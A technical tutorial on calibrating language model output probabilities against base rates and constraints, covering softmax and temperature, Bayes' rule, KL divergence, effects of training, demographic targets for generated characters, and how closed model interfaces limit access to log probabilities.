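# Calibrating language model probabilities against known base rates and constraints

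## What it means for a model's probability to match a frequency

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A program then draws one piece at random according to those probabilities. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

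Comparing a language model's probability with a frequency requires knowing the frequency. A polling firm that knows how a country's adults answered a question may want simulated respondents to answer in the same proportions. An insurer that knows one claim in a hundred is fraudulent may want fraud probabilities that it can trust and that are consistent with that rate. A model can produce answers in the right proportions but give unreliable probabilities, or the reverse.

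### From scores to probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

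In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) convert logits to probabilities for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. The difference of 0.3 between "all" and "the" therefore makes "all" about 1.35 times as likely.

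Temperature is a setting that the user (or the company running the model) chooses at the moment of sampling. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 leaves the four words almost level. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and it is the natural setting for asking what the model's own probabilities are. (The same division, with the temperature fitted to labelled outcomes, is a correction method called temperature scaling.)

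Changing the temperature widens or narrows the gaps between tokens' scores but never reorders the tokens, which limits the errors it can correct. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) described to a small model a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. If only heads and tails are considered, raising the temperature can lower that probability towards 50% but not below it.

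The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, each computed given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.77, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Long answers therefore have tiny probabilities even when their content is never in doubt. They also share probability with their paraphrases. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. The right quantity to compare with a frequency is usually the outcome distribution, which gives the total probability of all the texts that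 express each outcome.

### Two goals with one name

A model has confidence calibration on true-or-false claims if, among the claims to which it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ is true. For example, 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. This property of a collection of claims is weaker than it sounds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Because those numbers are the same for every answer, they don't help identify the model's mistakes.

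Distributional calibration is how closely the frequencies of a model's answers over many runs match a target distribution. A calibrated model asked repeatedly to flip a fair coin answers heads half the time. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) stresses that a single flip has no correct answer, unlike a question in question answering. A model that answers heads a thousand times in a row is therefore badly calibrated, even though each answer is acceptable on its own.

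Terminology varies across papers, so it is worth checking which sense of "calibration" is in use before comparing results. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, use the word in the distributional sense given here. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call failure to match a specified distribution "probabilistic" miscalibration and failure of confidence "semantic" miscalibration. They reserve "distributional" for the loss of variety among valid answers. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) records another use of "calibration", for removing a model's built-in bias towards certain tokens.

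Success at one goal does not bring success at the other, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, shows this in both directions. Its base version is trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version is trained further to follow requests. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and observed frequency. The ECE was 0.066 for the base version and 0.167 for the instruction-tuned version when used as a chatbot.

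Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked the same two versions for 200 draws from each of several stated distributions. They measured total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and, for two outcomes, equals the error in the probability of either one. The base version, which had done respectably on the exam, missed a five-way target of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10% by 0.30. The instruction-tuned version came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target, despite its poorly calibrated confidence. I would not take that as evidence of skill, since the same version missed a fair coin by 0.41.

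A model's labels can match the base rate even when its confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose 20% of a batch of emails are spam, and a model labels each email at random, writing "spam" one time in five and attaching 95% confidence to every label. Its labels match the base rate, but only 68% of them are correct ($0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8$).

A model can also state a probability in text, which should be checked separately. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the distribution, it correctly described a 70/30 split, but it then gave the same option in all 200 draws.

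### Base rates, constraints and Bayes' rule

A base rate is the share of cases in a stated population that have a given outcome, before considering anything specific to an individual case. The rate depends on the population, so fraud may have a very different base rate among all insurance claims than among claims that a clerk has already flagged.

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with evidence about the single case. It is simplest in odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes $A$ and $B$. For evidence $E$,

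$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

For the insurer with one fraudulent claim in a hundred, the odds of fraud before reading a claim are 1 to 99. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of fraudulent claims and 9% of honest ones. The phrase is ten times as common in fraudulent claims, so finding it raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A model trained on data in which half the claims were fraudulent would start from even odds and arrive at 10 to 1, or 91%. It weighs the phrase correctly, but its probability is about ten times too high because it starts from the wrong base rate. Multiplying its odds by 1/99 corrects the error, which in logits means subtracting a constant, about 4.6, from the score for fraud.

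Some requirements are wider than a base rate. A constraint demands that the average of some feature over the model's outputs equal a given value:

$$\sum_y p(y)\, f(y) = c$$

If half of the biographies a model writes must be about women, $f(y)$ is 1 when the biography $y$ is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is 0.5. The feature can also be a quantity, such as the subject's year of birth. A base rate becomes a constraint when someone decides that the model's outputs should reproduce it. Many distributions usually satisfy the same constraint, so one needs a way to choose among them.

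### KL divergence

The usual way of choosing is to change the model's distribution as little as possible, and the usual gauge of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered heads in 85% of calls when asked for a fair coin flip. The divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.85) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.15)$, about 0.34, with the target distribution first, and $0.85 \ln(0.85/0.5) + 0.15 \ln(0.15/0.5)$, about 0.27, with the model's distribution first.

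The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters most when a probability is near zero. If the model never answered tails for a fair coin, the divergence would be infinite with the target first, because the model rules out something that should happen half the time, but only 0.69 with the model first. Putting the model first also gives an infinite value whenever the model assigns some probability to an outcome whose target probability is zero. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) uses a different distance because some of its problems include options with a value of zero.

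### How training moves the probabilities

Developers first pretrain a model on text. At each token they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjust the network to lower the average loss. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. The difference, 0.15, is the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the second model's. Pretraining therefore moves the model's probabilities towards frequencies in the text, which may differ from frequencies in the world.

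Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument from tokens to whole answers. If a model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it puts 70% on its top answer, shifting some probability away from that answer on all those questions would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no such remapping of its confidence would lower its loss. They also assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds these easy improvements. Their experiments support this assumption when a base model answers directly. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems before answering, calibration broke down and the models became underconfident. This fits the theory, because a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

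After pretraining, developers train the model to imitate good responses to requests, which is called instruction tuning, and they usually train it on rewards as well. The model produces responses, a person or program scores them, and the developers raise the probability of those that scored well. Suppose a model's evidence supports answer A at 70% and answer B at 30%, and a right answer scores one point. Answering in those proportions scores 0.58 points on average, while always answering A scores 0.7. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, and a confidence read from that probability rises too. This is a fault of the particular reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reward training hurt calibration, while adding a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the model reports the true probabilities,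 improved it.

When several answers are equally good, a right-or-wrong reward scores them the same, but their probabilities still drift apart. The more common answer comes up more often in training, so it is reinforced more and its lead grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a structural property of maximising expected reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) attributes it to the dynamics of optimisation, since any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward. The second explanation seems more exact, though both papers rely on simplified models.

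Training by imitation, without rewards, can also make a model's sampling less accurate. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, and found that its average distance from stated targets rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after instruction tuning, then to 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training on checkable answers. The first rise came from imitation, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Extra training alone was not the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with more pretraining, much of it on code, sampled slightly better than its base, while the instruction-tuned version sampled far worse. A likely reason is that instruction data mostly pair each request with a single good response, so a model that fits them closely learns to put most of its probability on one answer. Instruction tuning seems to harm the calibration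 of a model's confidence less. In one family of Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, calibration remained fairly good after instruction tuning but became much worse after preference training.

### The order of work

Developers seldom publish what users need to know about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. The user therefore first has to choose the frequency that the model should match and the population it describes. The user then reads the model's distribution over the outcomes, from its token probabilities or from repeated samples, and measures how far it is from that frequency. If the gap is too large, correcting the probabilities outside the model with labelled outcomes, a base rate or wider constraints takes less work than retraining.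 Retraining is the last option because it also changes the model for every other use. The fine-tuning that Baldelli and colleagues tried made models much better at sampling, but made some of them worse at arithmetic.

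## Choosing the frequency the model should match

A correction moves a model's probabilities towards a chosen number, whether or not that number suits the task. A figure such as "1% of claims are fraudulent" can serve as a base rate only if the user knows which event it measures, among which cases and over what period.

### Event, population and period

The base rate has to measure the same event that the model predicts. An insurer may count a claim as fraudulent when a court convicts the claimant, when the company refuses to pay or when an investigator suspects fraud, and each definition gives a different rate. If the model predicts whether an investigator would suspect fraud, the conviction rate is too low a target, however accurate the court records are. The base rate and the prediction also have to use the same unit, because a customer who files five false claims adds five to a count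 of claims but only one to a count of customers.

The population should be the cases that the model will actually receive, and the period should resemble the time of use. Recent figures are often incomplete, though. Investigations take months, so last month's fraud rate misses frauds that nobody has confirmed yet, while the rate from three years ago is complete but may be out of date. (If the rate changes after deployment, the user has to correct for that separately.)

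A rate can also be marginal or conditional. The marginal rate is the share over the whole population, and a conditional rate is the share among cases with some known feature. Suppose a third of an insurer's claims are for cars and the rest are for homes, and that 2% of car claims and 0.5% of home claims are fraudulent. The marginal fraud rate is then 1%. For a car claim, the model should start from 2%, because the type of claim is known. If the insurer knows only the marginal rate, it should require the model's probabilities to average 1% over all claims, which allows the averages for car and home claims to differ. Requiring a probability of 1% for every claim would prevent the model from using a claim's details to adjust its estimate.

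### One case in two populations

Narrowing the population makes the rate more specific to the case, but every case belongs to many populations with different rates. Philosophers call the choice among them the reference class problem. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* gives the example of Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Among residents of south-facing apartments, 60% own a car, and among third-floor residents, 40% do, but the rate among people in both groups is unknown. The two known rates don't limit it. If each group has ten members and four people belong to both, all four might own cars, or none might.

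The usual advice, which Thorn traces to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable figures exist. This determines which class to use when one lies inside the other. When neither class contains the other, as with Robert, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and gathering data on the overlap. An insurer that can pull a few hundred files from the overlap should do that before trying a more sophisticated method.

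Thorn argues that a reasonable estimate is often possible without new data. Take every pair made of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keep only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is such a pair, so Thorn treats these pairs as a more specific class to which Robert's case belongs. If the two known rates are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the share of car-owning pairs is

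$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}$$

For 0.6 and 0.4 the result is 0.5.

The formula goes badly wrong for rare events, although its result for Robert looks sensible. It multiplies the odds in the two classes. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when the two features are independent both among owners and among non-owners, and half of all residents own cars. Suppose that 1% of all claims are fraudulent, against 3% of claims from one broker and 5% of claims on new policies. The formula gives a claim from that broker on a new policy a 0.16% probability of fraud, well below the 1% average, even though both features are warning signs. Dividing the product by the overall odds, as Bayes' rule requires under the same independence assumption, gives 14%.

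Another approach is to choose the class by how well it predicts. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, proposes using statistical model selection, which weighs a model's fit to the data against its complexity. For Robert, this would mean checking whether the floor or the side of the building better predicts car ownership among the other residents.

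Outcome data can also settle many disagreements between models. If one model gives a large group of claims much higher fraud probabilities than another, at least one model must be wrong about the group, and the insurer can check both against the number of claims that were fraudulent. The probability for a single claim is still partly a matter of choice.

### Rates that are themselves estimates

Data on a narrow class usually come from a small sample. Suppose the insurer investigates 200 claims, drawn at random from the class it cares about, and finds 12 frauds. The observed rate $\hat p$ is 6%, but another 200 claims would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of samples. The textbook version for $n$ cases is

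$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which here gives 2.7% to 9.3%.

This interval often contains the true rate less than 95% of the time, even in large samples, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 cases but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop occurs because counts are whole numbers. About 15% of samples of 592 have exactly one positive case, and at that size the interval for one positive case ends just below 0.5%.

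For samples of more than 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval. At the 95% level, it amounts to adding two positive and two negative cases before applying the textbook formula. The insurer's 12 of 200 becomes 14 of 204, and the interval runs from 3.4% to 10.3%. The adjustment matters most when the sample contains no frauds. The textbook interval for 0 of 200 contains only zero, and a base rate of zero would keep the probability of fraud at zero whatever the evidence. The adjusted interval extends to 2.3%. Both intervals account only for sampling error, so if the investigators missed some frauds, the true rate could easily lie outside them.

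The simplest way to carry the uncertainty forward is to repeat the calculation at both ends of the interval. If a phrase is ten times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, finding it in a claim raises the probability of fraud from a base rate of 6% to 39%. The result is 26% with a base rate of 3.4%, and 54% with a base rate of 10.3%. An insurer that investigates every claim with a fraud probability above 50% can't tell from this sample whether to investigate such a claim. More data would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many cases.

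One can also impose the rate on a model as a range. Exact constraints force a distribution to reproduce chance variation in a sample, which is a serious problem when there are many features to match. *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* therefore relaxes the constraints in maximum-entropy estimation, a method that picks the most evenly spread distribution satisfying them. It proves that the resulting estimates are almost as good as the best possible. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, give a more general treatment, in which penalties can replace fixed limits. A range also prevents unnecessary corrections. A model whose fraud probabilities average 8% over the insurer's claims is already within the range of 3.4–10.3%, whereas an exact target of 6% would cut that average by a quarter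 on the basis of only twelve frauds.

### Recorded frequencies and adopted standards

For the insurer, the recorded frequency is the obvious target because each claim either is fraudulent or isn't. Invented characters have no such obvious target because they have no true identity. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would be 50%. None of these figures is by itself a reason for a model to match it. Zheng and colleagues therefore distinguish a reference, which describes a population, from a target, which someone has chosen as the standard for a stated use.

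AP-Bench is a benchmark of 51,840 short texts, built to test how much this choice matters. Each of the six models wrote stories and character sketches about people in six jobs and 12 places, with 30 texts for every combination of job, place, format and type of prompt. Half of the prompts did not mention demographic attributes, while the rest told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any values. Another language model then extracted these labels, using only explicit statements in the text. One of the researchers labelled 432 texts by hand and found that roughly nine in ten of the extractor's labels were correct.

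The targets were shares of the resident population from censuses and surveys. The score was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. On the prompts that asked for the attributes, the combined score for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. A model that matched the targets exactly would have scored about 0.03 from sampling noise alone.

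Zheng and colleagues then scored the same texts against equal shares for every category. The scores for individual combinations changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. Some rose and others fell, so the combined scores moved much less, to between 0.462 and 0.558. The choice of standard matters far more where one group makes up most of the population than in the chief executive example, where 77% is too high by all three standards. About 94% of US adults in the survey that AP-Bench uses are straight, while equal shares across its four categories would make the target 25%.

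These scores describe what models write when the prompt requires them to specify every attribute. Without that requirement, the texts usually mentioned race, religion and sexual orientation too rarely to score. The prompt's language also made a difference in a preliminary test of a single model, where women made up 68% of the characters under English prompts and 43% under matching Chinese ones. A target for generated text should therefore specify the language of the prompts.

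Matching the actual workforce is easiest to justify when the goal is to represent reality accurately, as in simulating a labour market or a polling firm's respondents, or reconstructing a historical period. It is harder to defend as a default for fiction. The workforce's make-up reflects unequal schooling, barriers to promotion and discrimination, and invented characters need not repeat that pattern just because the statistics are accurate.

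For ordinary requests, Zheng and colleagues prefer matching the resident population. They argue that a prompt naming a country invokes the people who live there, and that each resident should count equally unless someone defends a relevant difference. The job provides no such difference, so each group gets its population share in every job. The argument depends on its first premise, which they openly assume rather than derive from the prompt. Readers who take "a CEO in the United States" as a request for a typical CEO will reject that premise.

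Equal shares weight each category equally instead of each person, which makes small groups much more visible. But each group's share then depends on the list of categories. If the categories are Christians, Muslims and everyone else, Christians receive a third of the characters, and listing Catholics and Protestants separately raises that to half. With population shares, splitting a category leaves its total unchanged.

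An evaluator can also report how many categories appear and how concentrated the outputs are without setting a target. This works for describing outputs, but preferring as much variety as possible makes equal shares the target, because they maximise entropy, the usual measure of spread. Missing data can also rule out a target. AP-Bench has usable population figures for religion in 11 of its 12 places, but for sexual orientation in only six and for race or ethnicity in only five.

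### Writing the target as a constraint

Suppose the user settles on the resident population for the prompt $x$, "a chief executive in the United States". With $f(y)$ again marking the texts about women, the constraint is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, f(y) = 0.498$$

A target over several categories needs one equation for each category except the last, because the shares must sum to one. A target over four categories of sexual orientation, for example, needs three equations.

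Some texts never reveal the attribute, and the user has to decide whether they count. If 80% of the texts reveal the character's gender and half of those are about women, then women make up 50% of the texts with a known gender but only 40% of all texts. Zheng and colleagues compute shares among the texts with a usable label. To impose a share $c$ in that sense, let $s(y)$ be 1 when the text reveals a gender and 0 otherwise, and require

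$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\bigl[f(y) - c\, s(y)\bigr] = 0$$

This still fixes the average of a feature, so methods that handle ordinary constraints can handle it too.

The user also has to decide whether the constraint applies to every prompt or only on average. The population target of Zheng and colleagues applies to each job separately. A marginal rate applies to the average over prompts, weighted by the share $\pi(x)$ of requests that use each prompt. If the rate is an estimate, a range can replace the single value. For the insurer, each prompt $x$ contains a claim, $f(y)$ is 1 when the response labels that claim fraudulent, and the 12 frauds in 200 cases give

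$$0.034 \le \sum_x \pi(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, f(y) \le 0.103$$

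## Reading a model's probabilities, and what a closed model hides

After settling the target, the user needs the model's own distribution over the same outcomes. The three ways to get it differ mainly in the access to the model they require.

| Method | Cost | Main error | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the answer strings | One pass through the model per string | Wordings missing from the list | Token probabilities for strings the user chooses |
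| Sample and count | Hundreds or thousands of responses | Chance variation, mislabelled responses | Text of the responses |
| Ask for a probability | One short response | Unknown until checked against outcomes | Text of the response |

### Scoring the answer strings

Let $A_k$ be a list of texts that express outcome $k$. The user adds up the probabilities of the texts for each outcome and divides by the total over all outcomes:

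$$\hat P(k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in A_k} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{y \in A_j} P(y \mid x)}$$

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, use this formula with one string per class. If every string is a single token, this is a softmax over those tokens' logits alone. The result has no sampling error but can still be badly wrong about the world. On tasks such as classifying sentiment and news topics, Estienne and colleagues found the uncorrected class probabilities extremely poor.

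Scoring one string per class is risky because an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, gives the example of a medical triage system run with two prompts that contain the same evidence. With one prompt, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.38 and "immediate escalation" 0.17. With the other, they have 0.20 and 0.35. Both prompts give the urgent outcome 0.55 in total, "routine follow-up" 0.35 and "insufficient information" 0.10. A user who scored only "urgent review" for the urgent outcome and renormalised would get 46% urgent and 42% routine from the first prompt, but 31% urgent and 54% routine from the second. The most likely outcome would appear to change even though the outcome distribution is the same. Sampling a hundred responses and looking for wordings that aren't being scored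 is an easy way to catch this.

Token probabilities are easy to misread when answers can be several tokens long. "New York" and "New Orleans" may share their first token, so that token's probability can't distinguish them. The probability that a response starts with "No" also includes responses such as "No doubt this is fraud". To score "No" as a complete answer, the user has to multiply that probability by the probability that the response ends there. Many users avoid the problem by having the model answer with a one-token code, such as A, B or C. The measurement is worth repeating with the letters swapped, because the model may favour one letter whatever it stands for.

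A single string can correspond to many token sequences. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given string the same way, called the string's canonical encoding. GPT-2's tokenizer makes "the" one token, but the model can also generate "t" followed by "he". Vieira, Liu and colleagues point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) that the exact probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, and that "Hello, world" has hundreds of them. The common practice of scoring only the canonical encoding can make the probabilities of all strings add up to less than 1.

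For short answers this loss is usually small, because the alternative encodings never occur in the training data. It also cancels in the formula above if every outcome loses the same share. Capital letters and leading spaces cause more trouble in practice, because "Yes", "yes" and " yes" are often different tokens, and each can have a substantial share of the answer's probability.

Dividing by the listed answers' total probability can also hide how small that total is. Suppose a model gives "fraud" 0.03 and "honest" 0.01, and puts the other 0.96 on requests to see the policy. Dividing gives a 75% chance of fraud, based on only 4% of the responses. The user should record the total before dividing. If the target includes refusals and "don't know" answers, as a pollster's may, they need their own outcome.

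### Sampling and counting

A user who samples whole responses doesn't have to list wordings or encodings in advance. But each response still needs a label, and the error from mislabeling doesn't shrink as the sample grows. For an outcome with a probability of 30%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 9 percentage points with 100 responses, 3 points with 1,000 and 0.9 points with 10,000.

The number of responses a user needs depends on what they want to know. One draw for each of 1,000 claims is enough to estimate the share of claims that a model labels fraudulent. Estimating how often the model would call each claim fraudulent takes many draws per claim, and 100 draws for each of 1,000 claims means 100,000 responses.

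An outcome that never appears in a sample may still have a positive probability. If its rate is $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, the chance of missing it in 300 draws is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. So if 300 draws contain no occurrence, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, the 95% upper bound after $n$ draws with no occurrence is about $3/n$, so bounding a rate at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such draws.

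These calculations assume independent draws from the distribution the user wants to measure. A temperature other than 1 changes that distribution, and so does top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. With a top-p of 0.98, the program can exclude a token that has a probability of 1%, and neither taking more draws nor reweighting them would recover it.

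### Asking for a probability

A stated probability is the easiest to obtain but the hardest to interpret. "How likely is it that this claim is fraudulent?" is a question about the world, while "How often would you label this claim fraudulent?" is about the model's own outputs. Either answer can differ from what the model does when sampled, as GPT-4o's handling of a 70/30 split showed. The stated number is also sampled, so it can change from run to run. Averaging several answers reduces that variation but does not correct any consistent error.

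Words such as "likely" are vaguer still. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, because readers take "high confidence" to mean a range such as 80–100%, and the range varies between readers. They suggest representing "maybe" as a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on 50%. About 95% of that distribution lies between 9% and 91%, so replacing "maybe" with exactly 50% would lose that spread. They fitted the curves for radiologists' phrases to a survey of how radiologists understand them.

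Users cannot calculate a margin of error for a stated probability from the number of draws. They have to establish its accuracy on cases with known outcomes. A stated probability is therefore a reasonable input to a fitted correction, but a poor way to find out how often a model will produce something.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer $y$ is then an average over all the chains $r$ that the model might write:

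$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

The final token's probability is $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $y$ given the prompt $x$ and the one reasoning chain $r$ that was sampled. Suppose 70% of chains conclude that a claim is fraudulent and then give "fraud" a probability of 0.99, while the other 30% conclude the opposite and give it 0.01. The model's overall probability of answering "fraud" is 69.6%, but a user who reads the final token's probability from a single run will see either 99% or 1%.

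Averaging the final token's probability over many reasoning runs gives the model's overall probability for an answer. This average is at least as precise as counting the answers from the same runs, but only negligibly more precise when nearly every chain ends in near-certainty. Reasoning therefore removes most of the advantage of token probabilities. Switching reasoning off makes the final token's probability easier to interpret, but the user then measures a different distribution from the one the model produces when it reasons.

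### What closed interfaces withhold

The user of an open model can compute every logit, but a closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the user sees only what the interface returns. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Google's interface would return log probabilities (logprobs) for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users have since lost some of that access. A post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two models return no logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash does return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users describe requests that used to work but suddenly began returning an error.

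OpenAI mainly restricts token log probabilities (logprobs) when a model uses reasoning. An error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained logprobs from those models by switching reasoning off, but got an empty list after also requiring the answer in a fixed format. According to EvoLink, a third-party service, gpt-6-astra doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, so this workaround wouldn't work there. Anthropic's interface returns no token probabilities.

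Providers are also removing control over sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Fable 5.2 always has reasoning on. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, can reject requests that set the temperature or top-p, or that supply the opening words of the response. It also omits the text of its reasoning unless the user asks for a summary. Sampling from such a model measures its distribution under the provider's settings. That distribution is the relevant one for predicting what the service will produce, but it may differ from the underlying softmax. The OpenAI thread about GPT-5.2 includes a claim that some GPT-5 models had accepted only 0.98 as a top-p value.

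A smaller complication is that Anthropic watermarks the text of several Claude models with a statistical pattern. Raschka's *Claude text watermarking* explains that a secret key and the preceding tokens influence the random choice of each token, so repeated draws from one prompt might be less independent than the formulas assume. One can test for this by adding an irrelevant request number to each prompt and checking whether the counts shift by more than chance would explain, though the number itself might also affect the answers.

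When an interface returns only the top few probabilities, the missing ones are unknown and shouldn't be set to zero. In Dixon's example, there are four outcomes and the interface returns 0.55 and 0.25 for two of them. The other two probabilities must add up to 0.20, but each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, so splitting the remainder equally is an assumption. If only one outcome were missing, its probability would be 1 minus the sum of the others. A list of top tokens in unrestricted text is harder to use, because part of the missing probability may belong to other wordings of the reported outcomes.

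These gaps limit the choice of correction. To subtract a constant from the logit for fraud, the user needs that logit, or at least the log-odds, for every claim. Without token probabilities, the user has to estimate the log-odds from repeated draws, and the estimate is infinite whenever all the draws agree. The user also can't use methods that compare a text's probability under two distributions, since these require the probability of the whole text. The user can still fit a function to stated probabilities or sampled frequencies, and select or reweight finished texts by their labels.

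A correction is also specific to the model version it was fitted on. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 June 2026 the company replaced the model it sells under the name chat-latest. A user's unchanged code would then have applied a correction fitted to the old model to the new one. Names that refer to one fixed version avoid this problem, but providers eventually retire those versions. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave users two months to switch models and refit. Refitting is much less work for users who have kept their labelled cases.

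### Recovering a probability from an indirect reading

Even complete token probabilities only describe what the model is likely to write, whereas the insurer wants the probability of fraud given the claim, which statisticians call a posterior. Dixon treats the model as an instrument for measuring that posterior. The evidence determines the posterior, the model converts the evidence into phrase probabilities, and a function fitted on cases with known posteriors converts those phrase probabilities back into a posterior.

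A model's posterior can be recovered from its phrase probabilities only if different posteriors produce different readings, a condition called identification. Suppose the phrase probabilities depend on how strong the evidence is but not on whether it favours urgent or routine care. Opposite conclusions then give the same reading, and no amount of data or fitting can tell them apart, though a different prompt or a finer grouping of the phrases might.

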